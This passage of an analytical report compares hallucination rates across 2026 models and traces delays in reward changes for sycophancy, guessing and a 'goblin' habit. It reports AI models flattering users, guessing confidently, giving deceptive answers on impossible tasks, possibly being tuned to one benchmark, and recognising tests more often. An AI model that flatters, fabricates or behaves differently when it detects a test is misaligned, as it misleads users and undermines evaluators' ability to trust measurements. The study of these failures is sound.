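| Gemini 3 Pro, Jan 2026 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Jan 2026 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 58% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 44 |
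| Gemini 4 Argon, Sept 2026 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 15% | 44 |

Google's models changed the most. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had the same 88 per cent hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro then got about half as many questions wrong as Gemini 3 Pro, with almost the same accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Gemini 4 Argon launched with 51 per cent accuracy and a 15 per cent hallucination rate. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, accuracy hardly changed, but wrong answers fell from 41 to 7 per cent of all questions, nearly all because the later models abstained more often.

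Hallucination rates also fell sharply at xAI. Grok 4 had a rate of 64 per cent and answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly. By April 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 17 per cent. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it was at most 20, which with that rate implies an accuracy of at most about 32 per cent. The model must have left more than half of the questions without a full answer. It is hard to tell from these figures whether it withheld answers it could have given or knew less than Grok 4.

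OpenAI's hallucination rates fell later. Artificial Analysis gave Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as both 26 and 28 per cent, and the rate for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was more than three times that, so around 80 per cent or higher. OpenAI's reward for admitting that a task is impossible evidently hadn't made GPT-5 cautious about obscure facts. The Decoder attributes a rate of 81 per cent and accuracy of 39 per cent to GPT-5.1, but those figures would give a net score of about −10, and GPT-5.1's was positive, so they probably belong to GPT-5. GPT-5.5 guessed about as readily as GPT-5. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers fell by 18 points while right answers rose by 6, so greater knowledge can account for about a third of the fall in wrong answers. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* puts Astra's rate at 54 per cent, but the 51 per cent that Tom's Hardware reports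 fits Astra's net score better.

Hallucination rates rose instead for Anthropic's models, which had the three lowest at launch. The rate went from 48 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus to 58 per cent for Opus 4.5 and about 73 per cent for Fable 5.1, which comes from a different line of models. Yet about 26 per cent of the answers Fable 5.1 gave to these questions were wrong, compared with 46 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers overall because it can answer many more questions correctly, even though it is less likely to abstain when it can't.

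GPT-6 Astra and Argon have the same net score when each error subtracts one point, because Astra gives more correct answers but Argon makes fewer errors. With no penalty for errors, Astra leads by 63 points to 51. With a penalty of three points, Argon leads by 29 to 6.

None of these series is perfectly steady. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records two changes in the model that grades the answers between January and August 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's published accuracy rose from 53 to 56 per cent without a new release, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Some entries must also be mistakes. At one point in spring, Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had scored 48 per cent at launch. By late April that figure no longer led the table. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but a change of that size can't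 explain Google's fall from 88 to 15 per cent.

### The new questions of October 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1. It halved the number of questions to 3,000 by removing those that models had largely mastered. It also dropped the 600 questions it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

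On 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. These figures imply that it got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, and left 37 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 was still the most accurate model at 68 per cent, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22 per cent wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent.

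Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. The leaderboard's summary names only the top three models on each measure, and Argon is not among them for accuracy or net score. Its net score was therefore at most 46, which limits its accuracy to about 49 per cent. It got about 2 per cent of the questions wrong and gave no full answer to about half or more. Carbon has the best balance of right and wrong answers, but Argon is the least likely to hallucinate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) mistakenly describes Carbon as the least likely to do so.

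Argon's change from 15 to 4 per cent is more likely to come from the new questions than from new training, since Google had announced the model only a month earlier, so it should not be read as progress. Some of Argon's errors on the old version may have been correct answers to questions with faulty answer keys. A cautious model makes few real errors, so a few bad questions can inflate its error rate several times over, while they hardly affect the rate of a model that guesses on everything.

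### Did the headline index change behaviour?

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number that developers and journalists often quote. In January 2026 it added AA-Omniscience to the index and dropped three tests, including MMLU-Pro, that gave credit only for right answers. This is close to a natural test of Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise guessing in popular benchmarks.

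The Artificial Analysis index now gives models a noticeable reward for abstaining. It weights accuracy at 10 per cent and one minus the hallucination rate at 5 per cent. With those weights, Gemini 3 Pro's results would contribute about 6 points to the index and Argon's more than 9, although Argon was slightly less accurate. According to Tom's Hardware, one point separated Carbon from Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of the index.

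But this formula differs from the plus-or-minus-one rule and has odd effects. A program that always abstains would score 5 points, nearly as many as Gemini 3 Pro. A model that already guesses a lot can score lower after learning something. Suppose Fable 5.1, with the September figures, learned the answers to one in every hundred questions, all of which it had been declining. Its accuracy would rise from 67 to 68 per cent, which adds 0.1 points. But its wrong answers would make up 24 of 32 failures instead of 24 of 33, so its hallucination rate would rise by about 2 percentage points, which subtracts slightly more than 0.1 points. The net score doesn't have this problem, since a new right answer always adds to it.

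Hallucination rates fell after January at Google, xAI and eventually OpenAI. The timing suggests that the headline index may have prompted the change in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was on the leaderboard by March. But the test had been public since November, and OpenAI had published its argument about guessing in September 2025, so the index was only one of several possible causes. There is also no comparison group of developers who didn't know about the index.

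Results from four models suggest that a headline penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained often before AA-Omniscience existed, so Anthropic must have had another reason for this, or used other training. The same goes for Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model from Meta whose 51 per cent rate was among the lowest when the benchmark launched. GPT-5.5, however, had a rate of 86 per cent about three months after the index changed. Claude Fable 5 took first place in the index by nearly five points in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. Its accuracy in September was 65 per cent and its net score was at most 43, so its hallucination rate was probably above 60 per cent. A developer with such a lead on other tests can ignore a component worth 4 or 5 per cent of the index.

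Developers' statements about their training don't settle the matter. OpenAI named hallucination as a target for GPT-5 before the index included any measure of it. Google claims that Carbon makes fewer unsupported statements than Argon and will leave an action undone rather than fabricate a result. As Tom's Hardware reports them, these claims describe the model's behaviour but not what Google rewarded in training. xAI penalised undesirable behaviour when training Grok 4.20, which may or may not have included confident guessing. At most, the leaderboard supports the conclusion that several developers learned how to make their models abstain, and that the index gave them another reason to do so.

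### Knowledge, search, refusal and tuning

Greater knowledge explains some of the fall in wrong answers but little of the fall in hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that accuracy on the test is closely related to a model's size, but The Decoder reports no such relationship for the hallucination rate. This would be expected if models gain knowledge mainly in pretraining and learn when to abstain in later training. Google's three models are the clearest case. Their accuracy stayed between 51 and 55 per cent, while the share of questions they declined rose from almost none to two in five.

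Search can't explain the results either, because models take AA-Omniscience without it. It is a much better explanation for improvements in products.

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1 per cent, by MiniCPM5-1B. With only about a billion parameters, that model can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question. Argon was clearly more selective, since it got half the questions right. It probably didn't withhold too many answers either. On the original version, it left about 42 per cent of questions unanswered or partly answered. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering those questions would have raised its score only if it got more than half of them right. That would have required an accuracy of around 70 per cent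 or higher when forced to answer every question, which no model on the leaderboard had reached.

Argon compares less well with Carbon. On version 1.1, Carbon got at least 10 per cent more of the questions right than Argon and only about 2 or 3 per cent more wrong. If we assume Carbon gave the same answers as Argon plus some extra ones, at least about four in five of the extra answers were right, well above the 50 per cent threshold. Argon either couldn't answer those questions correctly or declined questions it should have attempted. We could only find out which by running Argon with an instruction to answer every question.

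The remaining possibility is that developers tuned their models to this one test. Tom's Hardware cited two people who suspected Google had optimised Argon for benchmark scores to the detriment of the product, though they were talking about the model in general. Artificial Analysis had released 600 of the original questions to help developers make reliable models, so some developers may have trained on those questions or similar ones.

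For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reports that 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence against tuning than it looks, because the company made the comparison at launch, when it had just replaced the public questions and models had had little chance to memorise the new ones. Argon's low rate on the revised set is better evidence, because it shows that the model's caution extends to questions Google hadn't seen, though not that it extends beyond short factual questions. A model could learn to answer "I don't know" when asked briefly for an obscure fact, and still invent a reference in the middle of an essay. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, which makes that worry harder to dismiss.

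### Other tests and longer answers

A second factual test helps to separate knowledge from willingness to guess. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35 per cent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on FACTS Parametric, which tests factual recall without search, and 55 per cent lower on FACTS Search. On AA-Omniscience, the two models had the same hallucination rate. These results can both be true because FACTS apparently counts any question not answered correctly as an error. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly, but guessed as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro when it didn't have the right answer. A developer that published only the FACTS results could describe the model as much more factual, and users who asked about common subjects would probably agree.

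Google also reports that Argon hallucinates less. thezvi broadly accepts this but complains that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. The complaint is mainly about sycophancy, but it is a reason to give more weight to the outside test.

Long answers are harder to score, because one reply may contain dozens of claims and a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on open-ended requests for information, with search on or off. Its improvement on short-answer questions was smaller. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of without being penalized by a grader that counts only errors, whereas a model asked for that date has to guess or say it doesn't know.

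Stricter grading of long work doesn't necessarily reward that kind of omission. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to a memo or other document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. But a document that omits something the criteria require also fails. If the grader catches an invented clause, the document scores zero, the same as one that says frankly that the file contains no such clause. If the grader misses the invention, the document with the invented clause scores higher. Such a test therefore still favours guessing when a model can't find what the task requires.

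## How long developers take to change a training objective

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update the day after it decided the model was not behaving as expected. It announced a reward aimed at sycophancy 101 days later, and by then researchers had known about the failure for years. The length of the delay therefore depends on when one starts counting. The end date is also uncertain, because developers rarely say when they changed a reward. Usually the only evidence is a published statement, which may come long after the change.

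### Sycophancy, from 2022 to GPT-5

Perez and colleagues described sycophancy in large models in 2022. In August 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google, showed that models can be sycophantic even when they can tell a statement is false. All but the smallest models tested rejected false addition statements almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree with the statements when the user did.

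On 23 October 2023, Anthropic reported sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task, and named human preference judgments as a likely cause. That is a reasonable date for when the problem was first clearly identified, because the study covered both the sycophancy and the training signal that might be rewarding it.

By then, the Google study had already produced a patch, which reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples. Work on the reward came later. In December 2024, Papadatos and Freedman published a method that subtracts a sycophancy score from the reward. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal. This appears to be the first such statement from a major developer, and it came 654 days (about 21 months) after Anthropic's study.

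Tests that could stop a release came slightly sooner. On 2 May 2025, about 18 months after the study, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also said that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. The GPT-5 card reported sycophancy scores, but its sycophancy section doesn't say what score would have blocked the release.

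The same reward change took 102 days, rather than 654, if we count from 27 April 2025, when OpenAI recognised the problem with its update. Neither figure is quite right for OpenAI, because the 654 days start with a discovery at another company and the 102 days don't account for what OpenAI knew before the update. The fairest starting point would be OpenAI's earlier internal discussions, but the company hasn't dated them.

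### Hallucination, from Chow to GPT-5

The idea of penalising errors more than abstentions is much older than chatbots. Chow (1957) designed a system for recognising printed characters by assigning weights to errors, rejections (declining to answer) and correct readings, then minimising the expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the relation between the best such system's error rate and its rejection rate.

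Suppose a calibrated system declines whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10 per cent, and this leads it to decline 30 items in every hundred. If we raise the limit to 20 per cent and it declines only 20 items, each of the ten extra answers has between a 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, so the change adds between one and two errors on average. Adding up many small steps like this gives the error rate using only how often the system declines at each limit. The correctness threshold that Kalai and colleagues use follows from the same trade-off between wrong answers and declined ones.

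Developers had no general-purpose chatbot to train in 1970, so it would be unfair to say they ignored this solution for 55 years. A chatbot also has to learn when it is likely to be wrong, whereas Chow's 1957 system was given the statistics of the characters and the noise, so it could calculate the chance of an error.

A better starting date is 19 April 2023, when John Schulman, who had led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT, gave a talk at Berkeley. It was released as the Berkeley Talks podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he argued that fine-tuning can itself teach a model to hallucinate. If the fine-tuning examples include the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model never learned that name in pretraining, it learns to answer questions without knowing the answer. Examples can teach a model how to express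 uncertainty, but he thought reinforcement learning was needed to teach it when to do so.

Schulman also explained why OpenAI's reward at the time couldn't teach this well. It came from rankings, which don't show how much better or more correct one answer is than another, and raters often lacked the information to check a claim. The Bradley-Terry model turns rankings into rewards of different sizes, but the sizes reflect how consistently raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose 95 per cent of raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and 95 per cent prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. A guess then earns more reward on average than "I don't know" if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If raters can't spot most of the errors, and only 60 per cent prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, that threshold falls to about 12 per cent. The reward then favours much riskier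 guesses, even though nobody has decided that errors matter less.

Goldberg (2023), writing up the talk the same month, suggested giving a very high score for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0.2 and −1, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 60 per cent sure. Goldberg warned that such a reward would be hard to get right. Reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so developers might first have to teach the phrase through examples, and the model could then overuse it.

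OpenAI could measure abstention by 2024, when it released SimpleQA, a benchmark that counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. But in April 2025 the company released o4-mini, which abstained on 1 per cent of the benchmark's questions.

About 28 months after Schulman's talk, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5 card that it had rewarded the model for admitting that a task was impossible. This was the first stated change to the reward. The training tasks included coding without necessary access, browsing with broken tools and answering questions about missing images. OpenAI then tested the model on similar tasks and on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer.

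| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, coding | 47% | 17% |
| Abstained when it should have, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was much larger on tasks that resembled the training than on AbstentionBench. The two models differ in other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the pattern suggests that OpenAI changed the objective for particular situations and that only some of the effect spread to other situations.

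A month later, Kalai and colleagues argued for penalising wrong answers in evaluations. Their announcement says that OpenAI's latest models hallucinate less, but not that OpenAI now uses such a penalty in training for ordinary factual questions. The hallucination section of the GPT-5 card doesn't say so either. Wei and colleagues published a reward of this kind the same month, in work done at Meta, but they tested it on small research models and made no claim about Meta's products. It is hard to find a plain statement from a developer that it trained a released chatbot this way.

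### A habit OpenAI traced to one reward

The best-documented removal of a reward concerns a less serious failure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI noticed the increase but didn't find it especially alarming.

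The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, whose system card (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026) is dated 5 March. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured responses that mentioned the creatures over responses to the same tasks that did not.

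Training rewarded this failure in one situation, but it spread to others. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many more mentions of goblins in later fine-tuning data, which included some of the model's responses. The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

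GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward change came too late for that model. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI knew the cause by then but still needed a patch, so it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

### The four intervals

Each interval in the table starts from a reasonable date for when the problem was identified. The table also includes Grok 4.1, whose sycophancy score roughly tripled in November 2025, about five months before xAI described a training penalty for undesirable behaviour.

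| Failure and starting date | Patch | Rollback | Stated reward change | Independent check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in general, 23 Oct 2023 | Already available in research | None | 21 months | None that isolates the reward |
| GPT-4o update, 27 Apr 2025 | Same day | Began after 1 day, took about 24 hours | 102 days | None that isolates the reward |
| Grok 4.1's sycophancy, Nov 2025 | None known | None known | About 5 months, if the penalty covers sycophancy | None known |
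| Creature words, Nov 2025 | Within 6 months | About 4 months, by retiring the personality | Between 3 and 6 months | None known |
| Hallucination, 19 Apr 2023 | Browsing already available | None | 28 months, for impossible tasks only | After 31 months, GPT-5 still guessed on obscure facts |

The table's five rows cover only four separate reward changes, because the first two rows end with the same one. Three of the four were at OpenAI. Four changes are too few for a meaningful average, and they are unlikely to be typical, since companies have more reason to explain a failure that has become a scandal or a joke.

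Rollbacks are quick because the earlier model already exists, but they can't remove a failure that the earlier model also had. OpenAI had no earlier model that didn't hallucinate, and the version of GPT-4o it restored was still somewhat sycophantic.

### What delays a change

Creature words are a useful comparison because most of the usual obstacles were missing. A text search can find "goblin", and OpenAI had little commercial reason to keep the word. The company still took about four months to find the cause, partly because it hadn't treated the problem as urgent. It then removed the reward within about eight weeks of GPT-5.4's launch, so diagnosis can apparently take longer than repair.

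Sycophancy is much harder to detect than a particular word, because a grader has to judge whether the user deserved the praise. Even factual claims are hard to grade. People agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader of factual claims 75 per cent of the time, though on inspection the grader had often caught errors that they missed. A noisy grader may be good enough for tracking progress but risky as a reward, since training can reinforce answers that it wrongly scores highly.

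Developers could save time by auditing rewards before using them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how likely each value was to make a chatbot more sycophantic if a judge gave that value too much weight. This takes few resources, but it depends on the model's ability to detect sycophancy.

Developers have a reason to delay changing the training objective to reduce hallucination, because a model that withholds more answers can score lower on headline accuracy. On SimpleQA, the flagship gpt-5-thinking got 55 per cent of questions right and 40 per cent wrong, while its predecessor o3 got 54 per cent right and 46 per cent wrong. If gpt-5-thinking had withheld two more right answers per hundred questions, it would have looked less accurate than o3. It abstained on only about 5 per cent of the questions, far less often than gpt-5-thinking-mini, though this may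 simply be because it could answer more of them correctly.

Commercial pressure can favour reducing hallucination. In an April 2023 interview with Manke, Schulman suggested that ChatGPT may have caught on partly because it made up less than earlier models. He also described the models as trained to produce a message that "gets high approval from a human reader". Reducing hallucination can please users and still conflict with a reward based on their approval, because they often can't tell when an answer is false.

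Developers also have good reason to fear side effects. The April 2025 update went wrong after OpenAI added a reward signal, and quickly adding another in response could repeat the mistake. Small models have learned to abstain from questions they could answer, much as Goldberg had feared. A penalty for agreement can make a model contradict users who are right.

The cost of retraining seems a weaker explanation for delays of years. Changing a reward usually means repeating only post-training, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training. But the development of one model can overlap with that of the next, so a correction can miss a release that is already under way. GPT-5.5, for example, was in development during the investigation of the goblins.

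### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that cut off its addicted customers and then "unfortunately caved".

The comparison assumes that people missed the flattery. Some probably did, since users in experiments rate affirming answers more highly. But the same commentary attributes much of the anger to a botched launch, which left users with lower limits and less capable models. People may also have missed GPT-4o's style or disliked losing a familiar product without warning. The protests show that withdrawing a sycophantic model can anger users, but not how much of that anger was due to reduced sycophancy.

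OpenAI's response left the new reward used for GPT-5 in place but let subscribers keep using a model trained before that reward, which shows that a company can change its training objective and still sell a model that has the old failure.

### Changes that nobody announced

Developers may have acted much sooner than their statements suggest. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its primary reward signal "had been holding sycophancy in check" before the update, so some earlier reward must have discouraged flattery, whether or not OpenAI designed it to. Goldberg wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had invested heavily in reinforcement learning partly to encourage models to abstain when they didn't know. He was writing as an outsider, but his claim fits what Schulman said. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku also abstained often, though no public account describes a reward for doing so.

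On this reading, the 21 and 28 months measure how long OpenAI took to publicly describe a change. OpenAI could have first changed the reward much earlier, but too weakly. The delays would then look less like neglect, but it would be harder to argue that changing the objective is enough, since GPT-4o still became sycophantic and o4-mini still guessed.

A finished fix can reach users within months. OpenAI replaced the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, 49 days later. The company reported that the work behind the update had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Whatever the method, the time needed to ship an improvement doesn't explain a delay of two years.

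Developers could settle much of this without publishing their reward models. For each release, a company could state whether it had added, removed or reweighted a reward aimed at sycophancy or guessing, when it did so, and which model was the first trained entirely with the revised rewards. For sycophancy, it could report how often the combined reward scored a correction above a flattering answer on a fixed set of pairs, before and after the change. For hallucination, it would only need to publish the points that training gives for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". To show that the reward change caused any difference in behavior, the company would also have to train a second version without the change and let outsiders test both.
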